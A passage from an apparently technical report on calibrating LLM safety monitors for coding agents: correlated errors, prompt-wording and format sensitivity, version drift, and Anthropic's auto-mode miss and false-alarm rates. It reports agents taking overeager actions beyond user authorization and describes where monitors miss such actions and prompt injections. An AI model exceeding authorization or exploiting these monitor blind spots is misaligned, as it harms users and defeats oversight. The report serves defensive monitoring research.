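| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models on safety comparisons | 0.60 | 1.4 |

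The three strong models in the fourth row were about 92% accurate, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

None of these studies measured false alarms on ordinary traffic. Most benign items are easy, so shared false alarms may be rarer in use than on a benchmark. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.03 doubles the covariance, and the correlations in the table are 7 to 21 times that. Monitors would have to be far more independent in use than in these tests to keep the correlation below 0.03.

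A high rate of agreement doesn't show that monitors are accurate. Two monitors that each flag a random 1% of items will agree on about 98% of all items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found similarly inflated agreement among judges that labeled nearly everything "safe."

### Can a team reduce or model the dependence?

Choosing models from different companies only sometimes lowers the correlation. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. Pairing a leading model with a small open one brought the correlation down to 0.07. In the example above, a correlation of 0.07 would add about a quarter to the covariance of A and B at a base rate of 1%.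 At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would add about two and a half times as much as real misbehavior does.

Even very different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that a non-LLM decision model had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected, possibly because the written criterion pointed clearly to an answer that the human label contradicted. Monitors that all read the same policy would share any mistakes that come from it, even if different companies built them.

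Another option is to give the monitors different inputs, as in Steinhardt and Liang's setup. One monitor could read an agent's commands, another its written reasoning, and a third the changes to the files. A misleading phrase in one input should then affect only one monitor. But an authorized security test looks like an attack in all three inputs. Steinhardt and Liang show that errors need only be independent within each subclass, such as ordinary work, authorized security tests and real attacks. The monitors' outputs must then distinguish the subclasses, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish three.

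A team can also include the dependence in the model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for every pair of judges, with different values for positive and benign items. Fitted without labels, the model classified toxic comments with 79% accuracy, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. However, the study used equal numbers of comments from four levels of toxicity. With six judges, the model has 21 parameters for the positive class alone. At a base rate of 1%, the 3,000 training comments would have contained about 30 positives from which to estimate those parameters.

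Medical researchers have tested such models on less common conditions. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated five tests for a parasitic disease that 8% of people had. When a hidden factor linked the test results, the model that allowed for such a factor estimated the prevalence at 12% in one simulated dataset of 250 people and 37.5% in another. Simpler models gave similar estimates, so agreement between the models did not show that the estimates were right. True labels for 20% of the people improved the estimates drastically and mattered more than the choice of model. Monitoring teams have far more than 250 cases, but their positives are much rarer, and labeling 20% of a million transcripts would mean labeling 200,000 of them.

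Modeling the dependence works better when researchers know which tests are related. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which including the correct pairs of related tests substantially reduced the errors. But it cites earlier findings that the usual checks of model fit don't reliably identify those pairs. Biology can suggest which medical tests are related, such as two that detect the same antibodies, but nobody has a comparable theory of which transcripts two language models will both misclassify.

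### Using disagreement to choose what people read

Whenever two monitors disagree about an item, one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm on this logic, which doesn't require the monitors to be independent. A and B in the original example disagree on 4.2% of items, so their error rates must add up to at least 4.2%. If the team requires every monitor to be 99% accurate, at least one of them doesn't meet the requirement. The alarm can't identify which one, or whether it misses too much or flags too much, but people can find out by reading the items A and B disagree on.

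Of 10,000 items, monitor A alone flags 217 and monitor B alone flags 207. Suppose reviewers read all 424 and find 23 positives among A's and 13 among B's. A therefore catches ten more positives than B, and both raise the same number of false alarms. The other 9,576 items can't change this comparison, because both monitors gave the same answer on them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same fact to compare two judges.

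Disagreements are also a good place to look for positives. In this example, about 8.5% of the items that only one monitor flagged are positive, compared with 0.05% of those that neither flagged. The disagreements would make a useful band for the stratified sampling in the previous section.

If reviewers also read the 63 items that both monitors flagged, they will find 59 positives, bringing the totals to 82 positives caught by A and 72 by B. If the two monitors' misses are independent, A catches the same share of the positives B caught as of all positives, so the total number of positives is 82 × 72 / 59, or about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. Shared false alarms no longer distort the estimate because reviewers have removed them, but the total will still be too low if the monitors tend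 to miss the same positives. The 100 is therefore a rough minimum, and the 82% recall it implies for A is a rough maximum.

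## How much alert rates change with prompt wording, model and answer format

All five methods fit a setting to one monitor as it was on the day of the test. The team may later edit the prompt, the supplier may replace the model, or a programmer may change the answer format, while the cutoff of 80 stays in the code. Researchers disagree about how much these changes matter. Their results range from no measurable effect to a rewording that nearly triples the share of items a monitor flags.

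### Rewording the instruction

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested 12 versions of a prompt on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model judged whether six chatbots' responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set were harmful. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. They differed in whether they told the model to check each claim separately and whether they gave it the persona of an expert, with three wordings for each of the four combinations.

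The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the monitor called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Changing only the prompt wording moved the rate by up to 20.1 points within a single combination of model and answer format. For example, the monitor called 20.3% of the responses harmful when its prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation," and 37.5% when it began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric."

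The difference was largest for DeepSeek V3. It averaged 13.4 points across the six chatbots and was only 2.1 for GPT-4.1. When the rates were averaged over all six chatbots, the resulting rate varied by about 12 points, and copyright requests accounted for about 10 of those. They made up a quarter of the test set, and their rate varied by 39.6 points, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. In every other category, the rate varied by 5.4 points or less, but even a few points can be a large proportional change. For chemical and biological requests, the average rate was 5.5% and the range was 4.3 points, so a team that reviewed those alerts could see its workload double after an edit to the prompt.

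Zhang also compared models. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of responses as harmful, the highest rate of any model, and Sonnet flagged 7.9%, but this difference came mostly from the prompts. Zhang ran GLM-5 with only the third wording of each prompt, and Sonnet flagged about 17% of responses with those same wordings. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

### Changing which letter means "flag"

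Many monitors answer by choosing a letter. In the Safety-Flag tests described earlier, (A) meant "flag" and (B) meant "do not flag." Hu swapped the two letters in one test, and in another reworded the instructions but kept the letters the same. The table shows the results for three small models. Each dataset has about 100 harmful and 100 benign items. XSTest's benign items are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In Ethics, the model judges whether an action is wrong.

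| Model and dataset | False alarms / misses, original | Letters exchanged | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |

Llama's false alarms fell by two thirds, while its misses barely rose. Gemma went from flagging too much to flagging too little, and OLMo did the reverse. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept the same tendency on all three datasets. Rewording the prompt was less disruptive, and switched a model between flagging too much and too little in only 1 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

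A bias toward one letter would explain this pattern, and a team can cancel that bias if it is the same for every item. Let s be the log-odds of "flag" that the model would give without the bias, and let a be the amount that its bias toward (A) adds. With the original letters, where (A) means "flag", the log-odds of "flag" are s + a. With the letters exchanged, they are s − a. Averaging the two gives s, but requires twice as many model calls. To decide whether it needs the correction, a team can first run both versions on a few hundred items and compare the flag rates.

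### Asking for quoted evidence

Some teams ask a monitor to quote the passage that shows misbehavior, hoping to prevent unfounded alerts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 items, half of which showed misbehavior. Each model received one prompt that asked only for a verdict and another that also asked for categories, severity and exact quotations. The results for four of the models over all items were as follows.

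| Model | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

For three of the four models, asking for evidence lowered misses but raised false alarms by a larger amount. The clearest example is Gemini on violations of safety rules and permissions, where misses fell from 6% to 1% and false alarms rose from 40% to 66%. Gemini went from being 2.4 times as likely to flag a violation as a benign item to only 1.5 times as likely, so each alert became weaker evidence of a violation. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. On sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint in the question had swayed the answer, DeepSeek-V3 instead had more misses and fewer false alarms.

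Besides asking for quotations, the evidence prompt told the model to look for any "misbehavior-driven features that could degrade safety or reliability," a broader target than the other prompt's. It also told the model to be conservative and to report no misbehavior if the evidence was insufficient. Three of the models still flagged more than with the other prompt, so a team can't predict the effect of such an instruction from its wording.

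The false-alarm rates are probably overstated. For each harmful question, Yang and colleagues labeled the response that people preferred out of two as benign, but that response can still be harmful, and correctly flagging it would count as a false alarm. This affects both prompts equally, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the rates.

Adding a few labeled examples to the prompt had opposite effects on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. It cut GPT-4o-mini's misses from 36% to 18% but raised its false alarms from 32% to 48%. For DeepSeek-V3, it raised misses from 17% to 22% and cut false alarms from 41% to 35%.

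### Intended and unintended changes

A monitor's judgments should change when its owner makes the policy stricter, but not when an edit preserves the policy's meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both cases on records of agents' actions. They reworded a safety policy by restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning. The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations."

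They also reran the identical prompt three times, because a model's verdict can change even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The two middle columns show how many more verdicts changed than reruns alone would explain.

| Model | Changed by rerunning | Added by rewording, all kinds | Added by moving exceptions | Changed by strict-to-lenient switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
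| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The strict-to-lenient switch changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. For every model, the intended change had at least four times the effect of the rewording, and usually far more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five models, rewording the prompt had no measurable effect beyond rerunning it. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the models respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength."

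Rerun noise alone may explain the result that led Weng and colleagues to call GPT-5.6 Sol fragile, which is that 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after a rewrite that kept the meaning. Half of the labeled cases in their main sample were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so about 30% of the changes would fall in that group if they happened at random.

Their sample also makes monitors look less stable than they would be in use. Half of the main sample is cases that people labeled differently under strict and lenient standards, but such cases make up only about 10% of the source dataset. Rewording still had an effect on the clear cases alone, at 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku and 3.7% for DeepSeek.

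Verdicts can change without changing the alert rate if some items gain an alert while others lose one. But irrelevant additions to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, although some of those changes are rerun noise. If a monitor normally flags 1% of traffic and a new version number made it flag another 1%, its reviewers' workload would double.

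Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed answers on 153 of 735 meaning-preserving rewrites. A system that treats malformed answers as the highest risk, as the early Codex reviewer did, would have blocked all 153. Formatting failures alone can therefore raise the alert rate by about 20 percentage points, even if the model's judgments of the items stay the same.

The direction of a change in strictness is easier to control than its size. If the people who labeled the cases had applied both standards to a sample of 200 cases, half of them ambiguous, about 100 labels would have changed. Given written policies for the two standards, DeepSeek changed 141 verdicts and Claude Haiku changed 64. These policies may not match the labelers' standards exactly, but a team that writes "clear and significant" cannot reliably predict whether it will lose a third of its alerts or two thirds.

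Some prompt changes that are meant to alter a model's verdicts have little effect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models altered definitions of unsafe requests. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even in a neutral question. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, though applying the new definitions correctly would have changed more than 15%. Removing the definition barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the models were mostly applying standards from their training.

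When Alloula and colleagues renamed "safe" and "unsafe" as classes 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the models responded more than twice as strongly to the new definitions. A company whose policy departs from common safety rules could try neutral labels like these. It should also test the monitor on cases where its policy and the common rules give different answers, because a monitor that ignores the policy will still do well on the rest.

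### Equal flag rates, different alerts

A team that finds its alert rate has doubled can raise the cutoff until the rate returns to normal. This brings the workload back down, but the monitor may now flag different items than before.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) covers 1.25 million comments from news sites, each rated by several people. For 7.6% of the comments, at least half of the raters chose "toxic." Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% of the comments toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27% of a smaller sample toxic. Both models over-flagged comments that address someone directly. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you." Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were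 6% and 10%.

The pattern also appears in comments where no rater found anything wrong, which makes it less likely that the raters overlooked real rudeness. Editing the text gives more direct evidence. When Yue replaced "you" with third-person words in clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

Yue set each model's cutoff so that it flagged as many comments as the raters did, to remove the difference in flag rates. The cutoffs applied to 0-to-100 ratings from Haiku and Sonnet and to token probabilities from five open models. All seven models were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four second-person words as one with none.

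This bias can reverse a conclusion. Deeper replies in a discussion use "you" more often. On the smaller sample, toxicity fell with each level of reply by 0.16 percentage points according to the raters and by 0.22 according to Gemma 3 27B, but rose by 0.23 according to Haiku. All three flagged about 7.5% of the comments, and Haiku agreed with the raters on individual comments more often than Gemma did.

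Two obvious fixes for the false rise made it larger. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased it by about a fifth, and letting Haiku reason at length increased it by two thirds. Both tests used the original question and set no limit on how much Haiku could flag.

Two monitors with the same alert rate require the same amount of review, but they can flag different commands. Suppose a new version of a monitor for coding agents gives a higher score to every command that mentions a password, and the alert rate rises from 1% to 3%. If the team raises the cutoff until the rate is back to 1%, harmless password commands will fill much of the alert budget. An agent that deletes a backup without mentioning a password may now score below the cutoff, although the old version would have flagged it.

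### Why small changes can move many alerts

Models use few of the scores available to them. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 15,406 responses in several formats. A scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, two to three times as many as a scale from 1 to 5. With yes-or-no answers, two or more responses tied for the best score on 77% to 78% of prompts. Models also differ in where their scores cluster. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models used much of a 1-to-10 scale when scoring math solutions, while Qwen3-235B gave mostly scores near 10.

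When many items share the same score, a small change in scores can cause a large change in alerts. Suppose that of 10,000 items, 60 score 90 or more, 340 score exactly 85, and the rest score below 75. A cutoff of 80 gives 400 alerts. If a new prompt wording changes the 85s to 75s, the same cutoff gives only 60 alerts, even though the items are still in the same order.

Converting a cutoff from one scale to another is also unreliable, so a cutoff of 4 out of 5 has no dependable equivalent on a scale from 0 to 100. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers that models could use. After conversion to a common 100-point scale, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a scale from 1 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

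Tied scores also prevent a team from reaching its target. In the example, a team that wants 100 alerts can set a threshold that gives 60 or 400, but none that gives 100. It could choose 40 of the 340 tied items at random, but this ignores any differences the monitor could detect among them. A better option is to have the monitor score the 340 items ten more times and flag the 40 with the highest averages. This takes 3,400 extra calls, about a third as many as scoring everything once.

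Token probabilities can separate tied items without extra calls. *TrustJudge* (2025) replaces the single most likely score with the expected score:

expected score = Σ (score × probability of that score)

Suppose a model gives one item a 90% chance of scoring 20 and a 10% chance of scoring 30, for an expected score of 21. It gives another item a 60% chance of scoring 20 and a 40% chance of scoring 85, for an expected score of 46. The usual method takes the most likely score, which is 20 for both, so it would treat them alike. Some suppliers don't reveal these probabilities. Hu could not obtain them for GPT-5.4-mini, which reasons before it answers. An expected score also needs calibration before it can be read as a probability of harm.

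Without token probabilities, a team can average several answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings for each response and found that at least one in five differed from the most common one. Averaging reduces this noise. But repeating one prompt can't remove the effect of its wording, which is the same every time. If a team uses m wordings and runs each one k times, then

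variance of the average score = (variance between wordings) / m + (variance between runs) / (m × k)

Suppose an item's score typically varies by 10 points between prompt wordings and by 5 points between runs of the same prompt. Averaging sixteen runs of one prompt leaves an uncertainty of about 10 points, while splitting the sixteen runs evenly across four wordings reduces it to about 5.

Averaging scores over several wordings makes the monitor more stable but not necessarily more accurate. If every wording leads the model to over-flag "you," the averaged monitor will over-flag it too. Averaging also changes the scores enough to require a new cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, an item that scores 90 half the time and 40 half the time triggers an alert in half of single runs. Its average is 65, so the averaged monitor would almost never flag it.

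### Re-setting the cutoff on frozen traffic

If a change to the monitor shifts the scores but keeps the items in the same order, a new cutoff fully corrects for it. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found that, with 64 answers averaged per item, two other prompts changed the scale of the scores, but their rank correlations with the original were above 0.9 (1 would mean an identical order). This gives some reason to expect that a new cutoff can correct for much of the effect of a prompt change.

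A high rank correlation between two versions of a monitor is less reassuring when each flags only the top 1% of items. If scores follow bell-shaped distributions, two versions with a rank correlation of 0.9 share only about 56% of their alerts at that threshold. The correlation depends mostly on the vast majority of items, which neither version would flag.

Replacing the model can have a larger effect than changing the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared successive versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. When each version selected the top 30% of items, 37% to 59% of the selection changed from one version to the next. Every version selected the same number of items by design, so adjusting the cutoff could not have prevented this. Rerunning the same version also changed the selection, but the change between versions was 12 to 35 percentage points larger.

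A team can measure both effects by keeping a frozen set of ordinary traffic and running every new version of the monitor on it. It should store the raw transcripts, since the next version may need them in a different format. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the old monitor on the frozen set twice, to see how many alerts change without any change to the monitor.
2. Run the new monitor on the same set, and choose the cutoff that gives the intended number of alerts. To guarantee a limit on false alarms, use the rule for presumed-benign traffic from the earlier section.
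3. Compare the two lists of alerts, and have people read the items that only one version flagged.
4. Run the new monitor on a separate set of known positives at the new cutoff. Mixing these into the ordinary traffic would distort the flag rate.

The table shows a hypothetical result for 10,000 frozen items.

| Monitor | Cutoff | Alerts | Alerts shared with the old monitor's first run |
|---|---|---|---|
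| Old, first run | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Old, second run | 80 | 102 | 90 |
| New | 80 | 240 | 85 |
| New | 91 | 100 | 60 |

At a cutoff of 91, the new monitor produces as many alerts as the old one, but it drops 40 of the old alerts, compared with 10 for a rerun. Suppose reviewers find 12 real cases among the 40 dropped alerts and 5 among the 40 new ones. The new monitor then catches seven fewer cases for the same work. The team could keep the old version, revise the new prompt, or accept more alerts. Leaving the cutoff at 80, for example, would have dropped only 15 of the old alerts.

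A frozen set also helps explain a change in the live alert rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) mixes a fixed set of human-labeled items into the stream and has the current model score them repeatedly. New traffic can't affect the scores of old items, so a lasting shift in those scores means the model or its prompt has changed. This can reveal model updates that a supplier hasn't announced. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that even a model with a fixed version name may not have frozen weights.

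These checks need enough items near the cutoff. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used 48 fixed items to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, and recommends a larger test when the result is close to the limit for raising an alarm. Forty-eight random items would reveal almost nothing about a monitor that flags 1% of traffic, because they would trigger fewer than one alert on average. A team can include more items that scored just above and below the cutoff. Some of those will cross it even when the old monitor is rerun, so the team has to compare the new monitor's scores with that rerun rather than with the original scores.

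The frozen set becomes outdated as people use agents for new tasks. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged model can agree less with people over time because the cases have changed. A team needs to add recent traffic regularly and keep the old items for comparison. If the alert rate is steady on the old items but rises on the recent ones, the change in traffic caused the rise.

### Evidence on current models

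The largest effects come from weak models. Hu's letter test used 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the four models in the *AutoMonitor-Bench* table are also old or small. Zhang's study used a more capable model, but only one. The best evidence that rewording affects stronger models less is the GPT-5.6 Sol result, which comes from one policy and 200 items. Small models still matter because a staged monitor often uses a cheap one for its first check.

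Yue's findings are harder to dismiss as out of date because Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are recent models. A model can be unaffected by meaningless changes to its instructions and still be consistently biased about the items it reads. Rerunning or rewording the prompt wouldn't reveal this bias. Detecting it requires labels, or edits to the items that shouldn't change the answer, such as replacing "you" with "they."

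None of these studies measured how wording affects a monitor that flags 1% or less of ordinary agent traffic. In most of them, a large share of the items were harmful or ambiguous, so borderline cases were much more common than they would be in use. On ordinary traffic, a change in wording would probably shift the alert rate by fewer percentage points, but the shift could still be large relative to a 1% alert rate.

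A decisive test would run several current models on the same 100,000 ordinary agent transcripts and a few hundred recorded positives. Each model would receive about ten prompts that people had judged equivalent, in both yes-or-no and numeric formats, and would run each version at least twice. The researchers would set every numeric cutoff to flag 1% of traffic under one prompt, then count the alerts under the other prompts, with and without a new cutoff. People who didn't know which version had raised an alert would label a random sample of the items on which versions disagreed.

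If rewording the prompt changed no more alerts than rerunning the same prompt did, a team using those models could edit its prompt without much concern. If the number of alerts changed but the same items still scored highest, the team would only need to reset the cutoff. If different items scored highest, it would have to remeasure recall after every change.

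## What deployed coding-agent monitors show

A team that sets its cutoff from collected misbehavior assumes that its monitor misses real cases about as often as test cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for monitors that developers use every day, and Anthropic tested its monitor on both real and synthetic cases. Anthropic also measured auto mode with and without its second check, which helps show whether a staged monitor eases the trade-off between misses and false alarms or just moves to a different point on it.

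### Auto mode's three test sets

For the launch of auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 ordinary tool calls (commands and other requests) from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company. In each overeager action, Claude went beyond what the user had authorized, and an employee had denied the action at the time or somebody had flagged it later.

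| Test set | Error measured | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false-alarm rate is fairly precise. It corresponds to about 40 calls in 10,000, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. The 17% is far less certain, with the interval of roughly 9% to 30% given in the first section. That interval comes from a standard formula for small samples, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z = 1.96:

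[p + z² / (2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / (4n²))] / (1 + z² / n)

The 6.6% can't come from a simple count, since three misses in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

Both sets of real data have weaknesses. Anthropic used the 52 cases to tune the first check, so that check probably misses more than 6.6% of new cases. Somebody also had to notice those 52 cases, and a monitor may do worse on cases that nobody noticed. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone labeling the 10,000 ordinary calls, so they are best treated as presumed-benign traffic. If 1 in 1,000 of them was dangerous, about eight of the 40 blocks were correct and the true false-alarm rate was 0.32%.

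The next table applies the measured rates to 100,000 actions at two assumed base rates.

| Base rate | Checks | Dangerous actions blocked | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | First only | 93 of 100 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Both | 83 of 100 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | First only | 9 of 10 | 8,499 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Both | 8 of 10 | 400 | 2% |

If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, uncertainty about the miss rate changes the precision of both checks together only slightly, from 15% to 18%. The base rate affects precision far more, and nobody has published one for Claude Code.

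### Does the second check ease the trade-off?

The second check released about 810 of the 850 ordinary calls that the first had flagged, or 95%. It also released 11% of the real dangerous actions that reached it (1 − 0.83 / 0.934) and 4% of the synthetic ones.

The first check is 11 times as likely to flag an overeager action as an ordinary call. Among the items it flags, the second check is 19 times as likely to block an overeager action as an ordinary call. Multiplying the two ratios shows that the full chain is about 208 times as likely to block an overeager action as an ordinary call. The multiplication doesn't assume that the checks err independently, because the 19 comes only from items the first check had flagged.

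A stricter first check would also have reduced false alarms, but Anthropic didn't publish results for one. As a rough estimate, if the scores of benign and dangerous actions follow bell curves with the same spread, a monitor with 93.4% recall at an 8.5% false-alarm rate would have only about 59% recall at 0.4%. The two checks together reached 83%, so the second one probably does more than a stricter threshold would.

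The improvement comes from the reasoning, though, not from having two stages. If the reasoning check ran alone on every action, it would block everything the chain blocks and perhaps more. Its miss rate would be at most 17%, and at least 10.4% because the first check's misses account for at most 6.6 points of the chain's 17%. Its false-alarm rate would be at least 0.4%.

The first check saves money and time. Staging breaks what Anthropic describes as a trade-off between performance and cost. If a reasoned verdict costs ten times as much as a quick one and 8.5% of actions go on to the second check, the chain costs 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 units per action, compared with 10 for reasoning about every action.

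The cost rule from the earlier section gives a surprising answer about whether auto mode should have the second check at all. Adding it removes 8.1 percentage points of false alarms and adds 10.4 points of misses, so it pays off if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm < (1 − b) / b × 0.081 / 0.104

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the right side is about 780. According to Anthropic, a false alarm leads to a single retry, in which the agent usually finds another way to proceed. If a retry costs ten cents, the second check is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than $78. A deleted production database costs far more than that, which would favor blocking everything the first check flags.

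This calculation ignores that each false alarm does more harm when false alarms are frequent. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. With the first check alone, a session of 250 checked actions would have about 21 false denials on average, and roughly two thirds of such sessions would reach the limit of 20. Many users would then turn auto mode off. Anthropic built it mainly for people who would otherwise run Claude with no checks, so when one of them turns it off, recall on their sessions falls from 83% to zero.

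### From single actions to whole sessions

In the first section, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action gave a session of 100 checked actions a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. The chance of at least one such wrongful denial passes 50% at 173 actions and reaches 63% at 250.

But many actions skip the monitor, including edits to files inside the project. If only 80 of a session's 250 actions reach it, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 27%. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 test calls included calls that skip the monitor. If they did, the false-alarm rate per checked action is higher than 0.4%.

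The one published figure for whole sessions comes from Anthropic, which reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a denial between mid-May and August 2026. If false alarms were independent across actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce this figure in sessions with 26 checked actions. Longer sessions would also fit if the false alarms were concentrated in a few sessions, or if the monitor was more accurate on Gusto's traffic.

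Gusto's 10% denial rate would be the same if every denial were a false alarm, so it doesn't support either half of the conclusion Anthropic draws from it, that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks." Reading a hundred of the denials would give much better evidence.

Clustering also affects how often auto mode has to stop. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row during a session of 250 checked actions would be about 1 in 60,000. But an agent whose harmless action was blocked will often try something similar. If the monitor blocks half of such retries, the chance rises to about 22%. A false alarm leads to only one retry if the agent finds an alternative that the monitor allows.

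### Do synthetic cases predict real misses?

Auto mode missed 17% of the real cases (9 of 52) and 5.7% of the synthetic ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true miss rate on real cases were 5.7%, the monitor would miss nine or more of 52 independent cases only about 0.3% of the time. A company with a 90% recall target would have approved this monitor if it had tested only on the synthetic set, even though the monitor caught only 83% of the real cases.

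But the two sets also contain different harms. The synthetic cases are all data leaks, while the real ones include deletions and force-pushes, which users sometimes want. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor misjudged whether the user had consented. That mistake should be rarer on the synthetic set, because few users consent to sending their passwords to an unknown server.

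OpenAI's results suggest that the kind of harm can make a difference as large as Anthropic's threefold gap. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's auto-review monitor missed 0.7% of prompt injections (instructions planted in material the agent reads) in three attack categories, but 9.7% of overeager actions. That is a fourteenfold difference, and both sets of cases were synthetic. Either the kind of harm or the realism of the cases could therefore account for all of Anthropic's gap.

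A monitor's measured miss rate also depends on how researchers construct the test cases. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful synthetic attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. AISI calls it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks represent the harm that would occur in deployment.

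Researchers could separate the effect of realism from that of the kind of harm by writing a synthetic version of each recorded incident, with the same harmful action and the same ambiguity about consent, and comparing the miss rates. If the true miss rates were 17% and 6%, researchers would need about 130 independent real cases and 130 independent synthetic ones to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Anthropic had 52 real cases and has said it will keep expanding the set.

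More cases won't help if people disagree about what counts as a miss. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran into this problem when it tested auto mode for Anthropic. Its report, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. A monitor that waits looks worse if labelers mark the first step as the positive case, even if it always blocks the second, while a monitor that blocks early looks worse if they mark only the second. Apollo also asks what it means for a user to authorize an action in a task that runs for hours or days, which is the question behind most of the misses in the real set.

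### The August 2026 retest

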